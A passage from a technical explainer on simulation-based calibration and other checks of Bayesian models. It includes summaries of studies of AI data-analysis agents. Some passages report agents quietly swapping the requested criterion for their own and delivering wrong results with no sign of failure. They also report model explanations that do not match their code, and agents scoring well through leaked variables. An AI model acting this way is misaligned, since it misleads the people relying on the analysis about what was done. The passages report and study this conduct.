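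The sampler has lost the correlation between a and b, as in one of the faulty posteriors that Modrák and colleagues constructed. R-hat can't detect this, and neither can the ranks of a or b alone, but the ranks of a − b and of the joint likelihood should deviate from uniform after fairly few simulations.

A sampler can also omit the update for a parameter, which then stays at its starting value. Its rank is always 0 or the maximum. R-hat divides by the variance within each chain, which is zero, so software may return a missing value. In Python, checking whether a missing value is above 1.01 gives "false", so a script that searches for R-hats above 1.01 would report no problem.

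Samplers that choose which predictors matter have a subtler version of this fault. Each predictor has a switch γ that is 0 or 1, and its coefficient is exactly 0 when γ is 0. A sampler that updates the two separately gets stuck because a nonzero coefficient forces γ to be 1, and γ = 1 produces another nonzero coefficient. If all the chains start with γ = 1, they agree on the coefficient. If the prior gives both values of γ equal probability, SBC shows the fault, because in half the data sets the true γ is 0 while every draw is 1, so the rank is 0. Updating γ and the coefficient together fixes the problem.

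### Funnels and approximations

A hierarchical model estimates related quantities together, such as the effect of a course in each of eight schools. Each school's effect θⱼ comes from Normal(μ, τ), where τ describes how much schools differ. When τ is close to zero, all the effects must be close to μ, so the posterior narrows like a funnel. A sampler step size that suits the wide part is too large for the neck. The centred form samples each θⱼ directly. The non-centred form samples zⱼ from Normal(0, 1) and sets θⱼ = μ + τzⱼ, which describes the same model without the narrow neck in the prior.

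Xu and colleagues put the centred form into a program where it caused sampling problems, and the run produced an R-hat of 1.15 and 104 divergences. This fault makes up 10 of their 200 test cases, and most of the other faults were unrelated to sampling. Sampler diagnostics alone caught 6% of the cases, or about 12.

The non-centred form is not always better, because the data change the shape of the posterior. *Posterior SBC* (2025) notes that different data can favour different implementations of one model. The table shows how large the effect can be in the Stan programs that Zou and colleagues used as references. It gives the effective sample size of the worst-sampled parameter after 20,000 draws, as a median over 100 simulated data sets.

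| Model | Centred | Non-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Test results in eight schools | 665 | 7,593 |
| Radon levels by county | 15,161 | 4,591 |

The 95% intervals for the schools model had average coverage of 94% in the centred form and 96% in the non-centred form, so coverage alone would hardly have distinguished the two forms.

If a sampler rarely enters the neck of the funnel, its draws of τ are too large, and small true values of τ get ranks near zero. An analyst who discards fits with divergences removes much of this evidence from the histogram, and should therefore report the number of discarded fits with it.

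Variational inference replaces sampling with a search for the closest distribution of a simple form, so it produces no chains to compare with R-hat. Its mean-field version treats all parameters as independent. For two normally distributed parameters with a correlation of 0.8, the best mean-field fit by the usual criterion has the right means, but each standard deviation is only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the correct value. Its 90% intervals therefore contain the truth 68% of the time. This method fails SBC even on the individual parameters, which the Gibbs sampler that uses old values passes.

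### Which errors do the diagnostics catch alone?

The table compares what the two kinds of check show for each error.

| Error | R-hat and divergences | Simulation-based calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All mixture counts share one component | Warning on the first fit | Not needed to find it |
| Label switching | Warning unless all chains agree | Extreme ranks when they agree |
| Centred funnel | Usually a warning | Low ranks for τ, if the analyst keeps diverging fits |
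| Parameter never updated | R-hat may be missing | Every rank is 0 or the maximum |
| Wrong parameterization, link or Gibbs formula | Usually no warning | Parameter ranks fail |
| Wrong Jacobian | Usually no warning | Affected parameters and log prior fail first |
| Swapped indices | Usually no warning | Parameter ranks fail |
| Updates based on old values | No warning | Only quantities that combine parameters fail |
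| Unused parameter or skipped data | Usually no warning | Likelihood ranks fail |

Diagnostics are easier to interpret on simulated data. *What is SBC?*, the introduction to the SBC R package, says that any problem must then be a bug, because the data come from the model itself. Modrák's example of two identical subspecies is an exception, in which a correct program has trouble fitting an unlucky data set.

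Some warnings are harmless. In the same introduction, a correct model for counts triggers a message about rejected sampler steps in 94 of 100 fits. Such messages typically appear when the sampler tries an impossible value, such as a scale of exactly 0, during warm-up. They matter if they occur often within a fit. An AI analyst that treated every message as a bug would rewrite a correct program.

### Errors too small to detect

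In every SBC run, errors below a certain size can't be distinguished from random variation. The table assumes a program whose estimates are right but whose posterior standard deviation is too small. It shows how many simulated data sets an analyst needs for an 80% chance of detecting this error at the 5% level by checking the coverage of one 90% interval. The last column assumes 30 seconds per fit on one processor.

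| Posterior SD too small by | Actual coverage | Data sets needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.2% | about 110 | 1 hour |
| 10% | 86.1% | about 510 | 4 hours |
| 5% | 88.2% | about 2,200 | 19 hours |
| 1% | 89.7% | about 60,000 | 3 weeks |

Halving the size of the error roughly quadruples the number of data sets needed to detect it. A cumulative plot uses all the ranks and may need fewer data sets, but the number grows in the same way. *limits of SBC*, also from the package's documentation, demonstrates the problem by fitting a normal model to data from a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

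*What is SBC?* suggests looking at how much miscalibration the results leave possible. If 900 of 1,000 intervals contain the truth, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 92%. If the program's estimates are right, its posterior standard deviation could then be up to about 5% too small or 6% too large, which would change few conclusions.

Rare errors are more dangerous because they may not show up in the rank histogram. Suppose a program fails only when every count in a group is zero, which happens in about ten of 1,000 simulated data sets. Even if all ten ranks land in the top fifth of the histogram, the expected count there rises only from 200 to 208, well within the usual variation of about 13. But if the real data have a group of zeros, the posterior is wrong. The analyst can look for such errors by simulating only data sets that share the unusual feature. *Posterior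 SBC* goes further and tests calibration in the region of the posterior for the observed data, rather than over the whole prior.

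## What does it show about a badly chosen prior?

SBC draws its true values from the prior, so it can show whether a program uses the intended prior but not whether that prior was sensible. A "misspecified prior" can mean that the program's prior differs from the one the analyst intended, that the prior implies absurd data, that it conflicts with the real data, or that it is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite.

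### The program contains the wrong prior

SBC can detect a prior that was coded incorrectly if the simulator draws from the intended prior. Suppose an analyst models five daily counts with an unknown average and wants a gamma prior with shape 2 and scale 0.5, which has a mean of 1. The second argument of Stan's gamma distribution is a rate, so `gamma(2, 0.5)` has a mean of 4. The correct posterior is a gamma distribution with shape 2 + Σy and rate 2 + 5 = 7. The program's posterior has the same shape parameter but a rate of 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, so its draws are 27% too large. On average, about two thirds of them lie above the true value, and a test of the average rank needs about 25 simulated data sets for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the 5% level. With 100 counts instead of five, the draws would be only 1.5% too large.

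A missing prior is harder to notice. If the ten-readings program has no line for the prior, Stan gives every value of θ equal weight. The draws then follow a normal distribution around the average reading with a standard deviation of 0.632. The true θ also differs from the average reading by a normal error with the same standard deviation, so the ranks of θ are exactly uniform. For a given data set, the likelihood depends only on the distance between θ and the average reading, so its ranks are uniform too.

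The mistake shows up in the log prior density. Without the prior, the program's draws lie too far from zero. On average, the true value has a higher density under the intended prior than 63% of the draws, rather than the expected 50%. About 40 data sets give an 80% chance of detecting this.

The density ratio g explains why ranking the log prior works. When only the prior is wrong, the likelihood cancels in g, leaving the intended prior divided by the coded one, times a factor that is the same for every θ. If the prior line is missing, the coded prior is constant, so g gives the same ranks as the intended prior density. Modrák and colleagues suggest ranking the log prior whenever an analyst is unsure of the prior's code. A missing line is a reason to rank it in every check, because an analyst who believes they wrote the line won't be unsure.

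The density has to come from the intended prior, preferably as the person who requested the analysis wrote it down. If an AI analyst copies the program's prior into the simulator, the two priors match and every quantity passes, even if that prior is not the intended one.

### A prior that implies absurd data

A prior can look harmless and still imply data that nobody would expect. In a logistic regression for whether a patient has a disease, the intercept is the log-odds of disease for an average patient. A Normal(0, 10) prior on the intercept, where 10 is the standard deviation, puts 41% of its probability on a disease rate below 10% and another 41% on a rate above 90%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, those shares fall to 7% each.

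The ranks are uniform under either prior, because the simulator and the program use the same one. But extreme simulated data sets often cause problems during fitting. With the wider prior, about 65% of simulated studies have a true disease rate below 1% or above 99%, and in most of these, 50 patients would all have the same outcome. Such data barely limit the intercept on one side, which can make sampling difficult. The problem can be worse in models of counts. If the logarithm of the average count has a Normal(0, 10) prior, 8% of simulated averages exceed a million. An AI analyst that sees many failed fits in an SBC run should therefore look at the simulated data before it rewrites the program.

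Looking at data simulated from the prior is called a prior predictive check, and it requires no fitting. Bürkner and colleagues describe a version in three steps:

1. Choose a summary of the data that has a clear meaning, such as the share of patients with the disease.
2. Decide which values of it are plausible.
3. Simulate from the prior and see whether the summary falls in that range.

Parts of this can be automated. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) includes a test that converts prior draws to the scale of the outcome, divides that scale into equal buckets and passes the prior if every bucket holds a minimum share of the draws. With ten buckets, the narrower prior above puts 7 to 11% in each, while the wider one puts under 2% in each of the middle two. The test would be wrong for a rare disease, where a good prior should concentrate near zero, so a person still has to decide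 what is plausible.

Analysts sometimes take the plausible range from data. For *STAMP* (2026), a model of basketball shot charts, the researchers tried different settings for the widths of its priors and simulated 800 data sets under each. They compared two summaries of the simulated data with benchmarks from league data and kept a setting if both two-sided p-values exceeded 0.05. They then used all seven settings that passed to test how much the results depended on the prior widths.

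A p-value like this is small only when the real value would be surprising under the prior, so a prior that is far too wide can pass. If the ten-readings prior had a standard deviation of 100, a real average of 1.4 would have a p-value of 0.99, even though 62% of simulated averages would be above 50 or below −50. Counting the absurd simulations as well helps. *PriorWeaver* (2025), a tool for constructing priors, plots simulated outcomes so that analysts can spot problems such as negative incomes.

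Sometimes an analyst knows what plausible data look like but can't easily write a prior that produces them. Modrák and colleagues give the example of knowing roughly how much an outcome varies across a population, which is hard to express as priors on regression coefficients. They suggest discarding implausible simulated data sets and running SBC on the rest. Discarding these data sets is as safe as discarding failed fits.

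### A prior that conflicts with the real data

Suppose the laboratory uses its Normal(0, 1) prior for the ten readings, but the true θ is 6. The posterior mean averages 0.714 × 6 = 4.3. The 90% interval extends 0.88 on each side, so it typically runs from 3.4 to 5.2 and contains the true value in only about 3% of such studies.

SBC must still pass, because the simulator, the program and the sampler are still consistent with one another and the calculation doesn't use the real readings. A value of 6 or more comes up about once in a billion draws from the prior, so a run of 1,000 data sets would almost certainly not include one.

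Comparing the real data with the prior predictive distribution shows the conflict. Under this prior, the average of ten readings has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.4) = 1.18. An average of 6 is 5.1 standard deviations from zero, and an average at least that far from zero would occur less than once in two million studies.

Refitting with a much wider prior shows how much the conflict matters. Here, a prior standard deviation of 10 would raise the estimate from 4.3 to 5.98. *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models*, a tutorial for Stan users, includes this kind of sensitivity analysis and a simulation of how a prior's influence changes with sample size.

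An analyst can also measure the risk before collecting data by simulating from one prior and fitting with another, as Bürkner and colleagues describe for studies of statistical power. If the true values of θ have a standard deviation of 3 but the prior used for fitting has a standard deviation of 1, the model's 90% intervals contain the true value 64% of the time. This shortfall measures how much the conclusions depend on the prior and doesn't point to a bug, though it looks like a failed SBC run.

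### A prior that cannot be simulated

The prior p(σ) ∝ 1/σ is a traditional choice for an unknown standard deviation. It gives every tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, the same weight. There are infinitely many of these ranges, so the total weight is infinite and a computer cannot draw σ from the prior. The posterior can still be a proper distribution once there are data, but SBC starts by drawing from the prior, so it needs one of several workarounds.

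The simplest option is to run SBC with a proper prior, such as Normal(0, 1) on log σ, and then restore the original prior line for the real analysis. This tests the rest of the program but not that line or how the sampler performs with it.

Another option is to use a proper prior in the analysis too. Many priors described as flat are proper. For example, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 as its flat prior for regression coefficients. A prior that spreads log σ evenly between σ = 0.001 and σ = 1,000 closely approximates 1/σ and is easy to simulate from. But a third of the simulated data sets would have a σ above 10, so extreme data may again make the sampler fail.

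Analysts can also fix the true values and check coverage, as in parameter recovery. For normal data with an unknown mean and standard deviation σ, a flat prior on the mean and a prior proportional to 1/σ on the standard deviation give the same intervals for the mean as the classical t-test. The 90% intervals therefore have exactly 90% coverage at every true value, and any clear departure indicates a bug. In most other models, coverage matches the nominal level only approximately, so a small departure is weak evidence of a bug.

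Once the real data are available, the analyst can draw true parameter values from the posterior given those data, simulate additional data from them, and fit the program to the real and simulated data together. The posterior takes the place of the prior, so only the posterior has to be proper.

### Priors suggested by language models

An AI analyst usually has to choose the priors as well as code them. In the studies so far, language models are much better at judging the direction of an effect than its size or their own uncertainty.

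Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression*, gave three language models descriptions of two data sets, one on heart disease in 303 patients and the other on the strength of 1,030 concrete samples. The models proposed a moderately informative and a weakly informative normal prior for each regression coefficient. The moderately informative priors all had the right direction. The team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each prior was from the distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the prior is too narrow around a wrong value or much too wide. The table gives the averages.

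| Model | Heart, moderate | Heart, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

Each model expressed 60 to 70% confidence in its moderate priors, but these were closer to the data in only three of the six comparisons. None of the priors improved predictions significantly, which isn't surprising with this much data. Riegler and colleagues point out that a gap between prior and data may come from a problem with the data rather than the prior. In the heart disease data, for example, 46% of the patients have the disease, far more than in the general population.

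Language models also state their uncertainty poorly in other settings. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics and found that their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. If the errors are roughly normal, even 44% coverage means the errors are more than three times as large as the intervals imply. In the ten-readings example, a prior too narrow by a factor of three cut coverage from 90% to 64%. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Rescaling the intervals using questions with known answers brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but such questions are rarely available for a new analysis.

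These priors can still be useful when data are scarce. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, estimate that a language model's prior is worth about five observations. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked for each prior with 100 differently worded prompts and combined the answers. On each of the one synthetic and five clinical data sets they tested, at least one language model's priors beat a Normal(0, 1) prior at every sample size. In a private data set on urinary infections in people with dementia, the model using the suggested priors reached the same peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study.

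Zou and Liu set a harder test by comparing suggested priors with the best of several standard priors centred on zero, some of which adapt to the data. In 18 external problems with 20 observations each, the suggested priors clearly improved predictions in six, by 1.7 to 7.4%, and made them 9 to 57% worse in four. They also found that errors from differently worded prompts had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so using 100 such prompts adds little independent evidence.

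Of these studies, Zou and Liu's comes closest to checking the priors by simulation. In one experiment, they generated the true coefficients at random, so the language model's knowledge couldn't help. With 20 observations, the model's suggested prior raised the prediction error (log-loss) by 0.095 compared with Normal(0, 1). Letting the data determine the prior's width reduced that increase to 0.023. The experiment measures how much a bad prior worsens predictions, but it doesn't show whether the prior implies plausible data.

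None of the studies' main analyses included a prior predictive check for absurd outcomes. Riegler and colleagues considered simulating from the priors but chose the direct comparison because suitable summaries of the data can be hard to find. Capstick and colleagues drew from the prior predictive distribution only to decide between their method and having the language model make predictions itself.

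A prior predictive check would have been useful even for the baseline. The infection data have ten features, and Capstick and colleagues' baseline gives each coefficient a Normal(0, 1) prior. If the features are standardised and roughly independent, the log-odds for a typical day have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. About half of the simulated days would then have an infection risk below 10% or above 90%, which is a strong assumption for a prior they call uninformative.

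## What does a pass say about the real data?

A passed SBC run shows that the simulator, the program and the sampler agree on data simulated from the prior. People often also take it to show that the sampler was accurate on the real data set, that the model suits those data, and that the analysis answers the question someone asked. SBC can test only the first of these claims, and only after a change to the procedure.

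### Is the computation accurate for this data set?

Ordinary SBC averages over all the data sets that the prior can produce. If a sampler fails in a small part of that range, a few bad ranks can go unnoticed among hundreds of good ones, and the real data may fall in that part. SBC can also fail because of simulated data sets that look nothing like the real one, even though the sampler may work on the real data.

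The method in *Posterior SBC* moves the test to the neighbourhood of the real data, y:

1. Fit the program to y and keep several hundred posterior draws. Each one serves as a true value, θ′.
2. For each θ′, simulate a new data set y′ of the same size as y.
3. Fit the program to y and y′ together.
4. Count the draws from this second posterior that lie below θ′.
5. Check whether the ranks are uniform.

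Suppose the ten real readings average 1.4, so the first posterior has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.535. One draw from it is θ′ = 0.7, and the ten new readings simulated from that value average 0.6. All 20 readings then average 1.0. The second posterior has precision 1 + 20/4 = 6, a mean of 5 × 1.0/6 = 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.41. About 37% of its draws lie below 0.7, so with 99 draws the rank would be about 37.

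The ranks are uniform for the same reason as in ordinary SBC, with the first posterior in place of the prior:

p(θ′ | y) × p(y′ | θ′) = p(y′ | y) × p(θ′ | y′, y)

If the sampler fails on either fit, θ′ and the draws from the second fit will generally follow different distributions, and the ranks will be uneven.

The researchers assume the code is correct and use posterior SBC to look for bias in the sampler. Posterior SBC can also expose coding errors if the simulator is separate from the program, but it may be less sensitive to them than ordinary SBC. With the mistyped `normal(theta, 4)`, the 90% intervals contain θ′ 93.6% of the time in posterior SBC and 94.9% in ordinary SBC. The first figure is closer to 90% because θ′ itself comes from the faulty posterior. Detecting the error from coverage therefore takes about 500 simulated data sets instead of 250.

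They tried the method on three problems, including a hierarchical model of 50 groups with five observations each, in centred and non-centred forms. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulated data sets showed no clear problem with either form. They then ran posterior SBC on two data sets from opposite ends of the prior. In the first, the groups differed widely and the observations within each group were nearly identical. The centred form passed, but the non-centred form was miscalibrated for the overall mean and for τ, the spread between groups. In the second, the groups were nearly identical and the observations were noisy. The centred form overestimated τ, and the non-centred form did much better.

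Stan's diagnostics had already given warnings for the forms that failed, so this example doesn't show posterior SBC catching problems they missed. Posterior SBC does show which parameter is biased and in what direction, which R-hat and divergences do not.

The second problem was a predator-prey model fitted to records of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920. Ordinary SBC failed, but the failure didn't apply to the real data. The ranks of the joint log-likelihood fell outside their band, probably because independent priors on the growth and death rates allowed combinations that produce unrealistic populations and very difficult posteriors. The 250 fits took 6.5 hours. Posterior SBC passed because all its simulated data resembled the real records, and its 500 fits took 2.5 hours, about five times faster per fit.

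In the third, the researchers trained neural networks to produce posteriors for two models of decision times and brain activity. Such networks have no equivalent of R-hat, but repeated fits take almost no computing time. Ordinary SBC was satisfactory for both models. Posterior SBC, run on two real data sets, found minor problems with one model on one data set. For the other model, it found severe miscalibration on both data sets in a parameter for how long the brain takes to encode an image. A network trained on simulations is not guaranteed to be accurate on real data that differ from them, which may explain why only posterior SBC, which uses the real data, found the miscalibration.

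A pass still does not prove that the computation is accurate. The check can miss a small troublesome region of the posterior, and biases in opposite directions can cancel. The second fit also uses twice as much data as the real analysis, so its posterior is narrower and may be easier or harder to sample. If that is a concern, the researchers suggest using only part of the real data in the first fit, so that the combined data set is closer to the original size.

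### Does the model suit the data?

Passing posterior SBC doesn't show that a model describes the real data well, even though the check uses those data. The equation it checks holds for any model, including a badly wrong one, because the new data are still simulated from the model. Bürkner and colleagues place such checks at a stage that tests whether a model and its algorithm work "when their underlying assumptions hold".

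Suppose a shop records the number of complaints each day for 100 days. The counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. An AI analyst fits a Poisson model, the standard first choice for counts, whose single parameter λ is both the mean and the variance. The prior on λ is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.5. The counts add up to 400, so the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape 402 and rate 100.5. Its mean is 4.0, its standard deviation is 0.20, and its 90% interval runs from about 3.7 to 4.3.

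This posterior is exactly right for the Poisson model, so it passes ordinary SBC and posterior SBC, and it still passes when the log-likelihood is ranked as well. But real complaints come in clusters, and the average of 100 counts with variance 12 has a standard error of √(12/100) = 0.346, while the model assumes √(4/100) = 0.2. The 90% interval therefore extends 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.329 on each side, which is only 0.95 true standard errors, and contains the true mean about 66% of the time.

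A posterior predictive check can reveal the problem. The analyst draws a value of λ from the posterior, simulates 100 counts from it and calculates a summary T, such as the variance. After repeating this many times, the analyst compares the simulated summaries with the real one:

p = Pr(T(y_sim) ≥ T(y) | y) ≈ share of simulated data sets with T(y_sim) ≥ T(y)

A p near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. The table shows what an analyst might find for the complaints.

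| Summary of the 100 counts | Real data | Middle 95% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| Variance | 12 | 2.8 to 5.3 |
| Days with no complaints | 11 | 0 to 5 |
| Largest count | 16 | 8 to 13 |

The variance is more than 12 standard deviations from its expected value under the model. The mean matches, but that is no evidence for the model, because the analyst estimated λ from the same mean. *Posterior SBC* gives this double use of the data as the reason posterior predictive checks can be too optimistic. An AI analyst that checks only the mean will report a good fit for almost any set of counts, so the summaries should describe features that no parameter fits directly.

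Held-out predictive density avoids the double use. The analyst leaves out some of the counts, fits the model to the rest and calculates the probability that the fitted model gives to each count ỹ it hasn't seen:

log p(ỹ | y) = log ∫ p(ỹ | λ) p(λ | y) dλ ≈ log [ (1/L) Σ p(ỹ | λₗ) ]

where λ₁ to λ_L are the posterior draws and y is the data used in the fit. With ten groups of ten counts, the analyst can leave out each group in turn, so that every count receives one score.

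A total score is hard to interpret without a second model for comparison. The natural choice here is the negative binomial, whose variance, μ + μ²/k, can be larger than its mean μ. With μ = 4 and k = 2, the variance is 12. If the counts really follow this distribution, the Poisson model scores about −285 over 100 held-out counts and the negative binomial about −245. The difference of 40 has a standard error of about 14. Most of it comes from days with no complaints and days with more than ten, which have far too low a probability under the Poisson model. For example, the probability of a day without complaints is 1.8% under the Poisson model and 11% under the negative binomial.

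A high held-out score doesn't show that the analysis is sound, because a model can predict well by using information it shouldn't have. *LeakBench* (2026) tests AI agents that build clinical prediction models from hospital records. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the audit, because their models used variables such as length of stay, which isn't known at admission. In one comparison, the score was 0.28 with the leaking variables and 0.14 without them. Testing on held-out patients didn't reveal the problem because their records also contained the leaking variables.

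### Is it the right analysis?

*When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) cites the statistician Colin Mallows's "zeroth problem", which is whether the data are relevant to the question at all. SBC assumes that this problem is solved and that the right quantity to estimate has been chosen. It also usually doesn't run the code that loads, joins and recodes the real files, because the simulator passes clean numbers straight to the program.

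A program can pass SBC and still misread a missing value in the real data. Suppose the laboratory's tenth reading failed and the instrument recorded −9. If the other nine average 1.4, the correct posterior has mean 0.97 and standard deviation 0.55. A program that treats −9 as a reading returns a mean of 0.26. The program passes SBC because the simulator almost never produces −9. A posterior predictive check on the lowest reading would catch this error, but not if the instrument recorded failures as 0. The posterior mean would then be 0.90, and none of the ten numbers would look odd. *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark of hidden problems in tables, includes missing values recorded under ordinary-looking labels that the documentation doesn't explain.

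These checks also miss bad joins. If the table of readings is joined to a table of instruments that lists this instrument twice, each reading appears twice. The program then fits 20 readings instead of 10, and its posterior standard deviation drops from 0.535 to 0.41 although the data contain no new information. Unit errors can be even harder to spot. An effect in percentage points, read as a proportion, is 100 times too large, but the model fits the rescaled numbers equally well. A reader would suspect the error only if the prior were on the right scale or they knew what size to expect.

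With confounding, the program estimates an association accurately and the analyst reports it as an effect. A related error is to predict the wrong outcome. Suppose a child-welfare office wants to know the risk of harm to a child if it takes no action. For one type of case, that risk is 60%. In the past, the office intervened in nine out of ten of these cases, which cut the risk to 20% in those nine. The records therefore show harm in 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24% of cases of this type. For another type, the risk is 30% and the office never intervened. A model fitted to the recorded outcomes ranks the first type as safer. It can pass SBC and predict held-out records well, because 24% is the correct rate of harm given the office's past interventions.

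In this example, the fix is to train the model only on cases where the office took no action, which gives 60% for the first type. This works if the recorded features account for why some cases received help and others didn't, and if each type includes some cases without help. The data alone can't show whether the first condition holds, so someone has to judge it.

### How often AI analysts choose the wrong analysis

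Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave this kind of task to 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each request described the problem and the data and asked for code. The table shows how often the code estimated what the outcome would be without intervention when the request included no hint.

| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
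|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

When the request specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100% of the code was right. For the newer models, a plain description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes worked nearly as well. The models could therefore apply the method but often didn't unless prompted.

The models' explanations often didn't match their code. In 57% of their responses on child welfare without a hint, the newer models acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes but wrote code that didn't account for this. Analysts can't be relied on to correct such choices either. Zhang and Coston cite a study in which expert analysts followed their agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of decisions, such as the choice of outcome measure and target population.

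*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions about real data sets from published studies and textbooks. The model picked the right general strategy in 81% of cases, but specified every part of the design correctly in only 38%. Of the 108 incorrect designs, 42 left out variables that the analysis had to adjust for, and 24 treated an observational study as a randomised trial.

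Those figures probably overstate the harm. Another 28 failures concerned the label given to an effect in one type of design, and 83% of all the estimates fell within the reference's 95% confidence interval. But the scorer could rescale an answer that was off by a factor such as 100, so the accuracy figures may not reflect unit errors that would mislead a reader.

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether analyses written by language models return a known answer on simulated data. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error, 15.5% failed because they gave no usable estimate or one more than 50% away from the reference. With a tolerance of 10%, 27% failed. In an early trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so agreement between AI analysts is weak evidence that either is right.

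In a separate part of the study, nine models planned an analysis from a description of a real paper and then ran it on simulated data with the same structure. They recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases when they used their own design, and in 51.5% when the researchers gave them the reference design and its technical conventions. Choosing the design was a large part of the difficulty, but almost half of the attempts failed even when the models didn't have to choose it.

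Errors in handling the data are also common. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited an agent's work on 1,054 data analysis tasks. In 405 of them (38%), the agent delivered a result that scored zero but showed no sign of failure. When asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, it joined them without a matching condition and produced 25 rows instead of five. In another case, a join silently dropped a whole year. The agent ran on a light model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger one would probably do better.

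The same team built software that checks each operation against what the agent has seen of the data. The software cut the share of delivered results with data transformation errors from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share with errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A rule can reject a join that has no matching condition, but the right year or population depends on what the question means.

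Agents also replace the task with one of their own. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long bioinformatics analyses, between 22% and 34% of each agent's grouped failures came from using the agent's own criterion instead of the one requested. In one case, the agent tested only a list of candidate genes it had written itself, not the whole data set. Such an analysis could pass SBC, because the test begins with whatever data the agent selects.

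### Simulating the raw files

An analyst can extend the check to the loading code by writing the simulated data to files with the same columns, units, missing-value codes and duplicated identifiers as the real ones. The analyst then runs the complete pipeline on these files and compares its result with the true value.

In the example of the duplicated instrument, the 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time when SBC tests the model alone, but only 78% of the time when the analyst first puts the simulated readings and the real instrument table through the join. About 60 simulated data sets are enough for an 80% chance of detecting this shortfall at the 5% level, so the error is easier to find than the mistyped 4.

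*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that decides whether two drug products are equivalent. The researchers wrote each simulated study as a data file in the agent's usual format and ran the agent as it would run for a user. Its decision matched that of a separately validated rule in all 14 studies. This is a small sample. An agent that disagreed with the rule 19% of the time would still match it in all 14 studies about once in 20 attempts. Running a full agent is slow and expensive, so the number of simulated studies will often be limited.

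For larger tasks, the simulation can cover a whole company. *SynthCorp* (2026) generates databases in which, for example, a weekend discount raises simulated sales by a known rule, and an agent has to find the right tables before it can recover the effect. Its developers prioritized realistic structure and considered the actual data values much less important. The databases therefore suit a test of finding and joining tables, but a pass is weaker evidence that a method can cope with real measurements.

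Simulated files contain only the data problems that someone thought to include. If nobody knows that 0 means a failed reading, the simulator and the pipeline will both treat 0 as a real measurement, and the pipeline will pass. Building the files from the real ones and simulating only the outcome column helps, because it keeps the duplicated rows, odd codes and gaps in the other columns. Someone who knows how the instrument works still has to check the codes in the outcome column.

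### Simulating from a richer process

Recovery studies can also test a model on data that break its assumptions. The analyst simulates data from a more complicated process than the program assumes, then measures the resulting errors in the estimates and intervals. For the complaints, the simulator would draw counts from the negative binomial and the program would fit the Poisson model. The 66% coverage then measures how badly the intervals fail. The estimate of the mean is still unbiased, so the Poisson model would be adequate if the shop needed only an average, but not if it needed a range.

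Bürkner and colleagues give a non-Bayesian example. They simulated two groups of 40 observations from the same strongly skewed distribution and compared them with a t-test, which assumes normal data. Because the groups had equal means, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were clearly uneven. P-values calculated by simulation, without the usual approximation, were almost perfectly even.

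Confounding suits this approach because real data can't show how strong a hidden cause is. Suppose a treatment x has a true effect of 1 on an outcome, and a hidden cause u affects both:

x = u + v, outcome = 1 × x + γ × u + noise

Here u, v and the noise are independent, each with variance 1. A regression of the outcome on x alone gives estimates that average 1 + γ/2. The table shows the result for 100 observations.

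| Effect of the hidden cause, γ | Average estimate | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5% |

A hidden cause u with a tenth of the treatment's effect does little harm to the interval, but one with half the treatment's effect makes it almost useless. With 10,000 observations, the interval would be ten times narrower and even γ = 0.1 would make it useless, so more data make the reported uncertainty less trustworthy. SBC passes in every row of the table if its simulator leaves out u.

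Such a study turns "there may be confounding" into a question a specialist can answer, namely whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. It doesn't identify the true γ. An AI analyst can run dozens of these variations with little effort, but it chooses which assumptions to break, and it may not question the one that led it to the wrong analysis.

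## How well do the checks work on models written by AI?

Xu and colleagues counted how many planted faults Bayesian checks caught in probabilistic programs, measured how often language models wrote faulty programs from scratch, and tested whether the models could repair programs when given the check results. Other researchers have tested a rival approach, in which a language model reviews an analysis by reading it.

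### Planted faults

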